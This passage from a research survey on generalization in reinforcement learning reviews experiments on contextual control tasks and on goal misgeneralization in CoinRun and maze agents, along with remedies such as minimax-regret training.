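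They compared several ways of handling the context. One policy never received it, so it had to learn a single way of moving that worked in every context. This method is called domain randomization. Another policy received the two values as extra inputs. A third had to infer them. A network received about 25 of the last 128 steps and learned to predict how the body would move next, and its estimate of the context set some of the policy's weights.

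The table gives average returns in the order training / interpolation / extrapolation. The maximum is 100 for the point mass and 1,000 for the other tasks.

| Task | Training ranges | Ranges in the extrapolation test | Context hidden | Context given | Context inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | gravity 4.9–14.7, motor strength 0.5–1.5 | gravity 1–4.9 or 14.7–19.6, strength 0.1–0.5 or 1.5–2 | 907 / 909 / 578 | 900 / 904 / 546 | 915 / 918 / 585 |
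| Ball in cup | gravity 8–12, string length 0.24–0.36 | gravity 1–8 or 12–20, length 0.1–0.24 or 0.36–0.5 | 961 / 957 / 667 | 976 / 976 / 821 | 975 / 976 / 719 |
| Point mass | mass 0.5–1.5, motors normal or reversed | mass 0.1–0.5 or 1.5–2, motors as in training | 17 / 17 / 16 | 75 / 75 / 65 | 78 / 78 / 71 |
| CartPole | pole length 0.3–0.85, motors normal or reversed | length 0.1–0.3 or 0.85–2, motors as in training | 658 / 659 / 613 | 929 / 930 / 731 | 972 / 972 / 958 |
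| Cheetah | leg length 0.8–1.2, motors normal or reversed | length 0.4–0.8 or 1.2–1.6, motors as in training | 319 / 319 / 205 | 437 / 440 / 279 | 484 / 487 / 252 |

Interpolation barely reduced return. In every cell, the first two numbers are within four points of each other. Extrapolation reduced Walker's return by more than a third, and giving the policy the gravity and motor strength as context did not help. Context did help in the ball task, where a policy with it lost 16% of its return and a policy without it lost 30%.

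The last three rows are mixed tests, because only the mass or length is outside its training range, while both motor directions appeared in training. With an inferred context, CartPole lost 14 points out of 972, but Cheetah lost almost half its return.

An average over an extrapolation set can also hide large differences within it. When the policy inferred the context in the point-mass task, its return was still 76 or 77 at the heaviest masses, which were a third above the trained maximum. At masses between 0.1 and 0.2, its return fell to between 40 and 47.

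The point-mass policy with a hidden context had a generalisation gap of only one point, because it had already failed in training. Benjamins and colleagues explain how this can happen by showing that two contexts either share an optimal policy or have a state in common where they require different actions. Reversed motors produce such states everywhere, since the push that moves the mass towards the target in one context moves it away in the other. The policy had settled on a push that worked for only one motor direction, so it scored between 20 and 47 with that direction and practically nothing with the other. The same push can make the mass accelerate steadily away from its target, which might look as if the policy were seeking the opposite edge.

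Training on varied physics can even reduce performance in the trained contexts. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to imitate recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. A controller trained on the full range of conditions did worse within that range than one trained without the disturbances. The paper's explanation is that the first controller averaged its actions over conditions it could not tell apart. Learning to infer the conditions recovered much of the lost performance.

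### One factor outside the range, or both

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, tested cases where one factor was outside the training range separately from cases where both were. Their agent, Dreamer, learns a model of its environment and trains on sequences that the model generates. In CartPole, they trained it on 100 contexts, with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and pole length between 0.35 and 0.75. The test values ranged from 0.98 to 19.6 for gravity and from 0.1 to 1 for length. In Walker, they again varied gravity and motor strength, with the same training ranges as in the table above.

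A score of 0 matches the best random policy, and a score of 1 matches the available expert trained in the nearest context.

| Task and input | Context | Both factors inside | One outside | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, images | hidden | 1.000 | 0.701 | 0.149 |
| CartPole, images | given | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.334 |
| CartPole, measurements | hidden | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| CartPole, measurements | given | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
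| Walker, measurements | hidden | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.764 |
| Walker, measurements | given | 0.982 | 0.820 | 0.677 |

Where the scores fall, they fall from left to right, as the survey's rough ordering of difficulty predicts. But the drop depends heavily on which factor is outside the training range. In CartPole with images, Prasanna and colleagues found that the agent that received the context kept a perfect score outside the range when only gravity varied, but dropped to 0.374 when only pole length varied.

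The same agent's performance hardly dropped when it received measurements, such as the angle of the pole, instead of images. So it could handle the physics of a long pole, and the difficulty must have come from the images. The researchers saw a sign of this when they had the learned models redraw an unusually long pole, and a version that received the context as just another observation drew the longest pole from its training range instead. An agent can therefore lose ability because it misperceives a situation it could otherwise handle.

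Studies also differ in how far they extrapolate. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to swing up pendulums with five lengths between 0.07 and 1.58, inferring the length from recent movements. The test lengths ran from 0.01 to 10, more than six times the trained maximum. On a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 is the score of an agent trained only on the default value, it scored 1.01 inside the trained range and −0.03 outside. A four-legged robot trained with torso masses from 25 to 75 scored 1.04 inside that range and 1.06 on the masses outside it, which ran from 1 to 100. Because the score is relative to the default-trained agent, it would not show a decline at extreme masses if the robot and that agent deteriorated equally.

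### What a lower return shows

A drop in return can have two causes, and the regret defined earlier separates them. An agent's return is the best possible return minus its regret, so

drop in return = (best in training − best in test) + (regret in test − regret in training).

The first bracket measures how much harder the test is for any agent. A walker with a tenth of its normal motor strength and twice the Earth's gravity may be unable to walk under any policy. Benjamins and colleagues warn that extreme values can make a task impossible, and they propose measuring the average regret, which they call the optimality gap. The best possible return is unknown in most tasks, so they approximate it by training a specialist in each context. The comparison with experts in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* serves the same purpose. The raw returns for Walker in the first table include both brackets, so the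 fall from 909 to 578 overstates the loss due to the policy.

A specialist's score only approximates the best possible return, because the specialist may fall short of it. But an agent that scores 0.149 where a specialist scores 1 has clearly failed at something a similar agent can do. Since the reward is fixed and there is no designed proxy, the agent probably lost the ability to balance the pole, and we can't establish from its score that it was pursuing a different goal.

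Suppose Walker had learned to stay upright and moved forward only because that was an easy way to do so in training. Under stronger gravity it might stand still, and its return could be as low as that of a policy that was trying to walk but whose legs kept giving way. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to name the proxy in advance and measure its return too, perhaps as the time the figure spends upright. Even a high proxy return would need a comparison, because standing may be the best option for a figure that cannot walk. None of these studies was designed to make that comparison.

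### Factors that the agent changes itself

In all these tests the experimenter sets the context and the agent cannot change it. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp calls such factors allogenic; examples are gravity, limb length and the layout of the walls. He distinguishes them from autogenic factors, which depend on the agent's own behaviour or internal state, such as its battery charge, the wear on its joints or a subtask it has set itself.

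Biedenkapp expects environmental factors to stay mostly constant but sometimes change suddenly, as when a robot steps off a pavement onto grass. He expects agent-driven factors usually to change gradually during an episode, as when a battery runs down and the robot begins to prefer movements that use less energy. He argues that an agent should learn to treat the two differently, but he offers this as a research direction and reports no experiments.

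Under the strict definition of a CMDP, battery charge belongs to the ordinary state, because the context cannot change during an episode. The distinction is still useful for classifying tests, because an engineer can read the trained range of gravity from the simulator's settings, but the trained range of an agent-driven factor depends on what the agent did. If the robot with the charging mat always reached the mat with at least half its battery left, it has no experience of a low battery, even if the simulator allowed one. In a larger room made of familiar materials, its charge could then fall below the trained range partway through an episode, and its performance might get worse from that point.

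### How lost ability hides the goal

Goal misgeneralization requires an agent that still acts competently, so a shift that destroys competence makes the agent's goal hard to detect. Suppose the mat and the door are at opposite ends of the test room, and the robot reaches whichever one it heads for with probability a. A robot that heads for the mat earns an average reward of a, and one that heads for the door earns 0. The difference, a, shrinks to zero as the robot loses the ability to drive.

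To have a 95% chance of seeing the robot arrive anywhere at least once, an engineer needs n independent episodes with

1 − (1 − a)^n ≥ 0.95.

Two episodes are enough when a is 0.9, but it takes 59 when a is 0.05. Even then, an arrival may mean little, because a robot sliding around at random will sometimes end up on the mat.

Partial loss of ability can also look like a wrong goal. Suppose the mat is ten metres away, the door is five metres away in the same direction, and a heavy load makes the motors cut out after six metres. A robot heading for the mat will stop one metre past the door. Anyone who measured only its final distance from the two targets would conclude that it had been heading for the door.

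One remedy is to test the robot twice under the unfamiliar physics, first with the mat beside the door and then with the two apart. Suppose the robot reaches the mat in 95% of slippery rooms when the door is beside it and in 10% when it isn't. If the routes are about equally difficult, the slippery floor cannot explain the difference.

Moving the objects is simpler than changing the physics. If a familiar mat position is paired with a familiar door position in a new combination, the floor, load and motors stay as they were in training, so the robot will often still be able to reach either target. New combinations of physical factors are more likely to impair the agent's ability. In the CartPole experiment by Benjamins and colleagues described earlier, no agent coped reliably with unfamiliar pairings of pole length and update interval, although each value was familiar. The best factors to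 recombine in a test of goals are therefore those that determine where things are and have little effect on how the agent moves.

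## CoinRun: a coin that is always at the end of the level

An experiment with the video game CoinRun changes the position of one object but not how the agent moves. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the game in 2018 to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with fixed and moving obstacles between it and a single coin at the far right. An episode ends when the character hits an obstacle, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

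Langosco and colleagues used the Procgen version, where the only reward is 10 for getting the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was beside a wall at the right-hand end of every training level. They then tested the agents on newly generated levels, with the coin in a random reachable place.

With all ten random seeds, the agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Reaching the wall does not end a test episode, so an agent that gets there early has hundreds of steps left to turn back. *coinrun videos*, a web page with recordings from the replication by Shah and colleagues, shows the agent dodging monsters and obstacles as before, missing the coin and getting no reward when time runs out.

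Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents also ran to the end. This makes it less likely that Langosco and colleagues' agent ran there only because it forgot coins it had passed, although its network had no memory and received one image at a time.

Langosco and colleagues also give an example of a capability failure in CoinRun, where they corrupt the agent's images by changing the contrast. When they move the coin instead, the agent can still play the game.

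### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs through a level from left to right will touch some coins by chance. To measure this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. An invisible coin cannot attract the agent, so this is the success rate of an agent that is completely indifferent to coins.

Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so seeing the coin seems to have influenced where they went somewhat. But Shah and colleagues made the same comparison over 1,000 episodes and found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. They concluded that their agent hit coins by chance on its way to the end.

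In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline, a program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It collected the coin in 55.50% of random-coin levels. An agent trained with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. This is less than four percentage points above the baseline, so it is little evidence that the agent had half learned the goal.

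If the program also played 50,000 levels, chance variation between levels would account for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain its small lead. Making the coin invisible is the better control because it leaves the agent's skill unchanged. With this control, Shah and colleagues found practically no attraction to the coin, while Langosco and colleagues found some.

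### New combination or extrapolation

The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, except that the coin's position is changed. Whether that change counts as interpolation, extrapolation or a new combination depends on which context factors we choose, as it did with the charging mat and the door.

Suppose that in training the end wall is between 20 and 60 tiles from the start (these numbers are invented). A test level with the wall at tile 50 and the coin at tile 30 is a new combination if the factors are the wall's position and the coin's position. The same level is extrapolation if one factor is the coin's distance from the wall, because that distance was zero in every training level.

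The first description is incomplete if the coin lies 10 tiles from the start and no training level was short enough to have a coin there, because the test then also involves extrapolation on the coin's position. A set of random-coin levels can therefore mix new combinations with extrapolation, depending on the length of the shortest training level.

The environment's settings do not determine a unique answer either. The original game has no setting for the coin's position, because the coin is always at the end of the level. Shah and colleagues added one, expressed as a percentage of the level's length. On that scale, the coin was always at 100% in the original training levels, so every other position is extrapolation.

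The level has the same obstacles under either description, the same policies are optimal for each goal (getting the coin or reaching the wall), and missing the coin carries the same regret. None of the training levels were what Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call distinguishing, so no reward in training could have taught the agent to prefer the coin to the wall.

The expected difficulty, however, depends on how one describes the level. The survey's rough ranking puts a new combination below extrapolation, so the same level would get two different ranks depending on the description. To use the ranking as a prediction, an experimenter has to choose the factors before seeing the results.

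### A few random coins, or a wider strip

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. They counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end. With random coins in just 2% of training levels, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped further. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, tested shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%. In its plot, the rate of goal misgeneralization at 2% is roughly a third of the rate at 0%.

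The incentive behind this change was small. If an agent that heads for the wall collects about 59% of random coins anyway, as in the test by Armstrong and colleagues, it loses about 41% of the available reward in those levels. With random coins in 2% of levels, the loss over the whole of training is

0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008,

or less than 1% of the reward. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams scored their agents differently. But it suggests that the agents did not need much pressure to learn to go for the coin once some levels rewarded them for it.

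In this experiment, random-coin levels make up 2% of training and all of the test, so each is 50 times as likely in the test as in training. But the test no longer goes outside the range of levels covered in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore exclude this experiment from the zero-shot protocol they follow in the others.

Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at a random distance along the level and let it drop until it landed on something solid. In one set of training levels, the coin was in the rightmost 20%, which in their steps of 10% means at 80, 90 or 100% of the level's length. In about two thirds of these levels, then, the coin was near the end but not at it. They trained agents with ten random seeds, and these agents collected coins anywhere in the level.

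This is successful extrapolation in the coin's distance from the wall. Training covered distances from zero to a fifth of the level, and the test included much larger ones. The agents still pursued the coin because the training levels had weakened the correlation between coin and wall. An agent that ran straight to the wall would miss some coins and lose reward, so training favoured agents that responded to the coin itself.

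The reward did not rule out every proxy, though. An agent that learned to run to the last fifth of the level and look for the coin only there would have collected every coin in training and missed many in the test. Training did not penalise this policy, so the agents' success beyond the trained strip must have come from a bias of the network and the training algorithm. This bias plausibly arises because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Once it can detect a coin near the wall and steer towards it, it can probably do the same elsewhere, whereas ignoring coins outside the last fifth would take an additional rule.

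Langosco and colleagues' remedy was to place the coin anywhere in the level in rare cases, while Shah and colleagues often moved it a short distance. Neither amount of variation is enough in every environment. In a maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training did badly however widely they spread the goal around its usual corner.

### Running right or reaching the wall

An agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level might be heading for the wall or moving right for as long as it can. Both proxies lead to the same behaviour in every training level, and moving the coin does not distinguish them either. In 2021, Koch and colleagues described the learned objective as reaching the far right end of the level.

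To test whether the agent was going to the end wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall there that the agent could walk through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. If these episodes are independent, the true rate of stopping is below 2.6% with 95% confidence. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall".

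Langosco and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), so it has two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current state.

Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a visible coin and some without, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. The actor then moved on to places that the critic rated lower.

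Langosco and colleagues also mapped the gradient of the critic's estimate, which shows how sensitive the estimate is to each pixel. The end wall stood out in these maps at least as much as the coin. The researchers are cautious about the maps because it is often hard to tell whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate, and they accept that the coin might still matter somewhat.

### How the actor and the critic came to differ

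The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, but each has its own final layers and its own task. During training, PPO compares what happened after an action with the critic's estimate. If the result was better than the estimate, PPO makes the action more likely in similar states. The critic's estimate therefore affects how the actor learns, but only the actor chooses actions. In a test without further training, the estimate no longer changes the actor's behavior, even when the actor leaves the place with the highest estimate.

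Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different rules from the same experience. Their different tasks may explain why. In training, moving or jumping to the right was a good choice almost everywhere, and the episode ended as soon as the agent reached the coin, so the actor could do well without recognising the end of the level. The critic had to output a number that changed with the agent's prospects, so it needed some visible sign that the reward was near, and a tall wall is a much larger sign than a coin.

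Training also gave the algorithm no chance to correct the disagreement. No training level had space beyond the wall, so no agent could go there and get less reward than expected. The actor's rule and the critic's rule both worked in every state that came up in training.

Repairing the critic may not repair the agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue a proxy even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. For the same reason, a researcher cannot infer the agent's goal from the critic's estimates alone. Here, those estimates would have suggested that the agent's goal was to be at the wall, but the test with a permeable wall showed otherwise.

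### Whether the agent registers the coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask for help. They again trained an agent with PPO on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin placed at random. When the agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose the next action. They tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the agent's action probabilities.

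Help increased the reward under every measure. But the agent asked for it mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests then came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on the random-coin levels to decide at each step whether the expert should take over. One helper, which received the raw images, called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the activations of the agent's penultimate layer, called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% of steps without one. It seemed to respond to ledges, where many of the coins lay. This suggests that the agent's internal features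 do not represent the coin.

That fits the behaviour at the wall, but it is indirect evidence. Ledges may have been easier for the second helper to use than a weak signal of the coin, and the agent's earlier layers may contain information that the penultimate layer has lost. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also did slightly better than their invisible-coin baseline, which would be hard to explain if they had not detected the coin at all.

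### A method that learns from the test levels

Armstrong and colleagues proposed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) as a remedy for agents whose training levels all have the coin at the end. ACE uses images from the new levels but no rewards from them. Two of the five authors, Armstrong and Gorman, list the company Aligned AI Limited as their affiliation. The paper describes the algorithm as proprietary and explains how the team used it but not how it works, so other researchers cannot check that part from the paper.

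The agent trained on the usual levels and recorded which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 random-coin levels, moving mainly to the right, and stored the images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

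A person then looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and chose the correct one, providing one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on random-coin levels, using the chosen candidate in place of a real reward. A second version, the "prudent" agent, skipped the human choice and tried to maximise the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Random-coin levels in which it got the coin |
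|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the ACE agent as more than a four-fold improvement on the standard agent, because it beat the random program by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent beat the random program by 3.63. But the ACE agent collected only about a fifth more coins than the standard agent. They also show a level in which the ACE agent turned back for the coin while the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages are.

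The ACE agent still failed in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained for the same time with the true reward, so we cannot tell how many of these failures came from an imperfect reward function and how many from poor play. The paper says that the method could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation, but tests it only in this game.

This is also an easier problem than the one Langosco and colleagues set, because it is no longer zero-shot: both versions of ACE learned from random-coin levels before the final test. Those 50 levels had no reward labels, but they separated the coin from the wall, which no training level had done. The human choice then added information about the goal itself. The 50,000 levels in the final test were new, but the agent had already encountered that kind of shift.

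## Maze with cheese: a goal tied to a corner or to a dish

In CoinRun, an agent can reach the end of most levels by moving right and jumping, but in a maze it has to find a new route each time because the walls differ. Langosco and colleagues modified Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse earns a reward by reaching a piece of cheese. Following an idea from Evan Hubinger, they put the cheese in the top right-hand corner of every training maze. When they tested the mouse in new mazes with the cheese in a random place, it ignored the cheese and went to the empty corner.

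The mouse could reach the corner only by solving an unfamiliar maze, so it had kept its ability to navigate. The cheese was always in the same position during training, so any other position is extrapolation on that factor.

### Cheese near the corner, but not always in it

Langosco and colleagues then weakened the correlation between the cheese and the corner. They placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right of each training maze and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

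If the region is a square four units wide, the cheese is away from the corner in about 15 of every 16 training mazes, so an agent that goes to the corner and stops there nearly always fails. The reward therefore rules out that simple proxy. But, as with the coins in the last fifth of a CoinRun level, it does not rule out a policy that seeks the cheese only when the cheese is inside the region and otherwise goes to the corner.

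An agent with this second proxy would also do better in the test as the region grew, because more of the test positions would be inside the region. Rising test scores are therefore weak evidence that the agents had learned to seek cheese wherever it was.

The reward also barely discourages a detour through the corner. The agents' discount factor was 0.999, so each extra step reduces the value of the cheese by 0.1%, and a 20-step detour reduces it by about 2%. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about a different game. Training in that game contained the information needed to tell the goal from the proxy, but pursuing the proxy still scored well enough that agents learned to do it.

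A network can also respond to both the cheese and the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) compares a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in two versions of the same maze. When the researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with the cheese, the mouse ignored the cheese. The same pattern worked in a second maze with different walls and the cheese in the same place, which suggests that it encoded the cheese's location. When the researchers opened a path to the square in the top right-hand corner, the mouse became more attracted to that corner. If a network has both tendencies, loosening the correlation in training may change their relative strength without removing either.

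### A fixed corner and a movable dish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified mazes in which they could control the correlation exactly. Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid in which every square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse receives the whole layout as input and has up to 128 steps to reach the cheese, which gives a reward of 1.

The experiment compared tying the cheese to a corner with tying it to a dish. In the first task, the cheese is usually in the top left-hand corner. In the second, it usually shares a square with a dish, and the two can be anywhere in the maze.

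| | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in an ordinary training level | always in the same corner | anywhere, on the dish |
| Proxy goal | reach the corner | reach the dish |
| Cheese in a test level | anywhere | anywhere, placed separately from the dish |
| Kind of test if training has only ordinary levels | extrapolation on cheese position | new combination of cheese and dish positions |
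| Does reaching the proxy end the episode? | no | yes |

In the corner task, one factor, the position of the cheese, stays the same throughout training. In the dish task, the cheese and the dish both vary in position across the whole grid, but their positions are linked. At test, both objects are in familiar positions, but the mouse has never had to choose between them. As with the coin and the wall, one could call the dish task extrapolation by treating the distance between the two objects as the factor.

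Ordinary levels in both tasks are non-distinguishing, because the quickest route to the proxy is also the quickest route to the cheese. Most test levels are distinguishing, but a few are not. In the corner task, for example, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels with randomly placed cheese.

The researchers mixed a share α of test-like levels into training. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and included 0 and 1 for comparison. As with the random coins in CoinRun, any α above zero brings the test inside the range of levels covered in training, so the test counts as interpolation.

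At the smallest shares, however, the training sample contains very few of these levels. Each run of standard training used 200 million steps, in batches of 256 parallel games of 128 steps. With one new level per game, that makes about 1.6 million levels. When α is 0.00001, only about 16 of them have the cheese in a random place, so the mouse encounters it in only a small fraction of the grid's 169 squares, although the distribution covers every position.

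### A high average return permits the wrong goal

Standard training maximises the expected return over a fixed distribution of levels. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so suppose training ends with a policy whose expected return is within ε of the maximum. As before, β is the share of distinguishing levels in the test, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every distinguishing level is C-distinguishing, so pursuing the proxy there can reduce the return by more than C.

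In their first theorem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the training maximum is optimal for the proxy in the test and falls more than βC short of the best possible return for the goal.

The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than C. In ordinary levels this policy loses nothing, and in distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, so

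loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε.

In the test, a share β of levels each cost it more than C, so

loss in the test > βC.

For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.9, this policy loses at most 1% of the maximum possible reward in training and more than 90% in the test.

Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows that training may end with such a policy, not that it will.

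A share α above ε does not guarantee safety either, because the proof assumes the largest possible loss in each distinguishing level. If the policy loses only 0.1 on average in those levels, its training loss is 0.1α, and it remains acceptable until α exceeds 10ε. Since nobody knows ε for a trained network, an engineer cannot use the theorem to decide how many distinguishing levels to include.

### Minimising the worst regret

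The second theorem concerns a different objective, called minimax expected regret. Instead of a fixed distribution of levels, training uses an adversary, a part of the training program that selects the distribution on which the current policy has the highest expected regret. The aim is to find a policy π that minimises this worst case:

min over π of (max over Λ of E[regret(π, c)]), with c drawn from Λ,

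where Λ can be any distribution over the permitted levels.

The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy could take the best route in every level and have zero regret. The minimum worst-case expected regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could have selected, including the test distribution.

This argument does not involve α or the proxy. The adversary could put all its weight on one level, so the regret must be at most ε in every level, however rarely the original generator would produce it. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be an approximate solution to the minimax problem.

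If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a distribution within η of the worst, the bound rises from ε to ε + η.

Hidden information can be more harmful. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. It can only guess, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. The minimax objective then gives it no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 in other levels, even where it can see the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the theorem for hidden information adds this unavoidable regret to the bound.

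The guarantee is also limited to the levels the adversary can choose. In the dish task, these include every pairing of cheese and dish positions, so the bound covers the new combinations in the test. A maze of 20 by 20 squares, or one with an unfamiliar kind of trap, is outside this set, so the theorem gives no bound for it. Minimax regret therefore protects against rare or unusual levels that the designers have made available, but it doesn't solve extrapolation.

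Keeping regret below ε in every level is also much harder than keeping the average loss below ε. The two theorems compare these objectives but don't show whether any practical algorithm comes close to keeping regret that low in every level.

Another possible adversary would select levels where the policy gets a low return, regardless of the best possible return. This works badly because it favours unsolvable mazes, where no policy can get any return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner task, unsolvable levels made up around 80% of the adversary's collection for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The mice then performed poorly even with the cheese in its usual corner. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so maximising regret does not favour it.

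### Three ways to choose training levels

The experiments used one standard training method and two approximations to minimax regret. All three updated the policy with PPO, as the CoinRun experiments did.

In domain randomization, the program repeatedly draws a new batch of levels from the fixed training distribution, lets the mouse play them and updates the policy. If 1% of the levels in the distribution have the cheese away from the corner, about 1% of the mouse's training levels do too. In the control tasks, "domain randomization" referred to policies that could not observe the context, but here the mouse sees the whole level.

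Prioritised level replay adds a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, the program draws new levels from the training distribution and measures the mouse's regret in them without training it. In others, it trains the mouse on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates. The program keeps the levels with the highest regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, a level with the cheese elsewhere will have high regret and stay in the store, so the mouse will keep facing it until it learns to reach the cheese.

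The third method, ACCEL, adds level editing. After each round of training on stored levels, the program makes 12 small random changes to those levels, measures the mouse's regret in the edited versions and stores the ones with high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but not move the cheese or the dish. Editing could therefore produce many variants of a distinguishing level the program had already found, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

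Both regret-based methods require the best possible return in a level. A practical estimate is the highest return the mouse has ever achieved there. This estimate can fail when the mouse follows the proxy most consistently. If the mouse has gone straight to the corner on every attempt and never reached the cheese, its best and current returns are both zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, as it would be in an unsolvable level.

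The researchers therefore also tested an ideal version that calculates the best return from the shortest path. If the cheese is d steps away, the best return is 0.999^(d−1). This calculation is easy in a small maze, but most practical tasks have no such formula.

### How many distinguishing levels were enough

With domain randomization, mice in the corner task pursued the proxy until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. About 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish task, and 2% in CoinRun, so the necessary share varies from task to task.

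By the estimate above, a 1% share in the corner task means about 16,000 training levels had the cheese in a random place. This was still too few, because the mouse got a reward for going to the corner in the other 99% of levels.

In the corner task, every regret-based method produced mice that went to the cheese at the same share of 1%, and some methods succeeded at lower shares. Level editing with the exact regret calculation was the most robust, working at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. It needed only a few distinguishing levels to start with, because it could keep them and make variants. Prioritised replay with estimated regret was the least robust. In a third task, with keys and chests, poor regret estimates made level editing worse than domain randomization.

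The mix of training levels supports this explanation. In both cheese tasks, the adversary selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the original distribution. As α fell, it selected fewer of them, and the mice eventually went back to pursuing the proxy. None of the practical methods therefore achieved a result independent of α, which the second theorem guarantees for an ideal method.

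The regret-based methods also took 80 minutes to run instead of 40, because they had to play extra levels to measure regret. To see whether extra training alone would close the gap, the researchers ran domain randomization for up to 1,500 million steps in the dish task. With a share of 0.001, the mice gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, extra training helped less, and even after 1,500 million steps domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

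### Why the corner was harder to unlearn than the dish

The two tasks differ in other ways, so their thresholds do not show that extrapolation is ten times harder than a new combination. Taking the dish ends the episode, and the mouse loses the whole reward if the cheese is elsewhere. Visiting the corner causes only a short delay, and the mouse can still find the cheese afterwards. The reward may therefore discourage taking the dish more strongly than visiting the corner. The corner also never moves, so the mouse can reach it without attending to any object.

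The network's input matters too. In the dish task, the network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. One grid shows the cheese, and six identical grids show the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish grid to make the network more likely to use the dish, because cheese and dish would otherwise play symmetrical roles in training.

When the researchers reduced the six dish grids to one, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small values of α. Adding grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce mice that pursued the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The extra grids changed neither the reward nor which levels were distinguishing, so the difference must come from how easily the network could learn each goal. The 1% threshold therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of six grids.

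### Different goals in different parts of the maze

An average over many mazes can hide where a policy fails. For the corner task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze layout with a fixed starting square and made 122 versions, each with the cheese in a different place. They mapped the average return for each cheese position. With larger α or a more advanced training method, the mouse succeeded at more positions. Some maps showed positions where the policy did badly although it could handle the cheese elsewhere.

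A policy like this goes to the cheese in some positions and not in others, so its goal is neither simply right nor simply wrong. A few test levels could easily miss the failures. The maps come from one layout and one training run per setting, so they show that such failures occur, but not where they usually occur.

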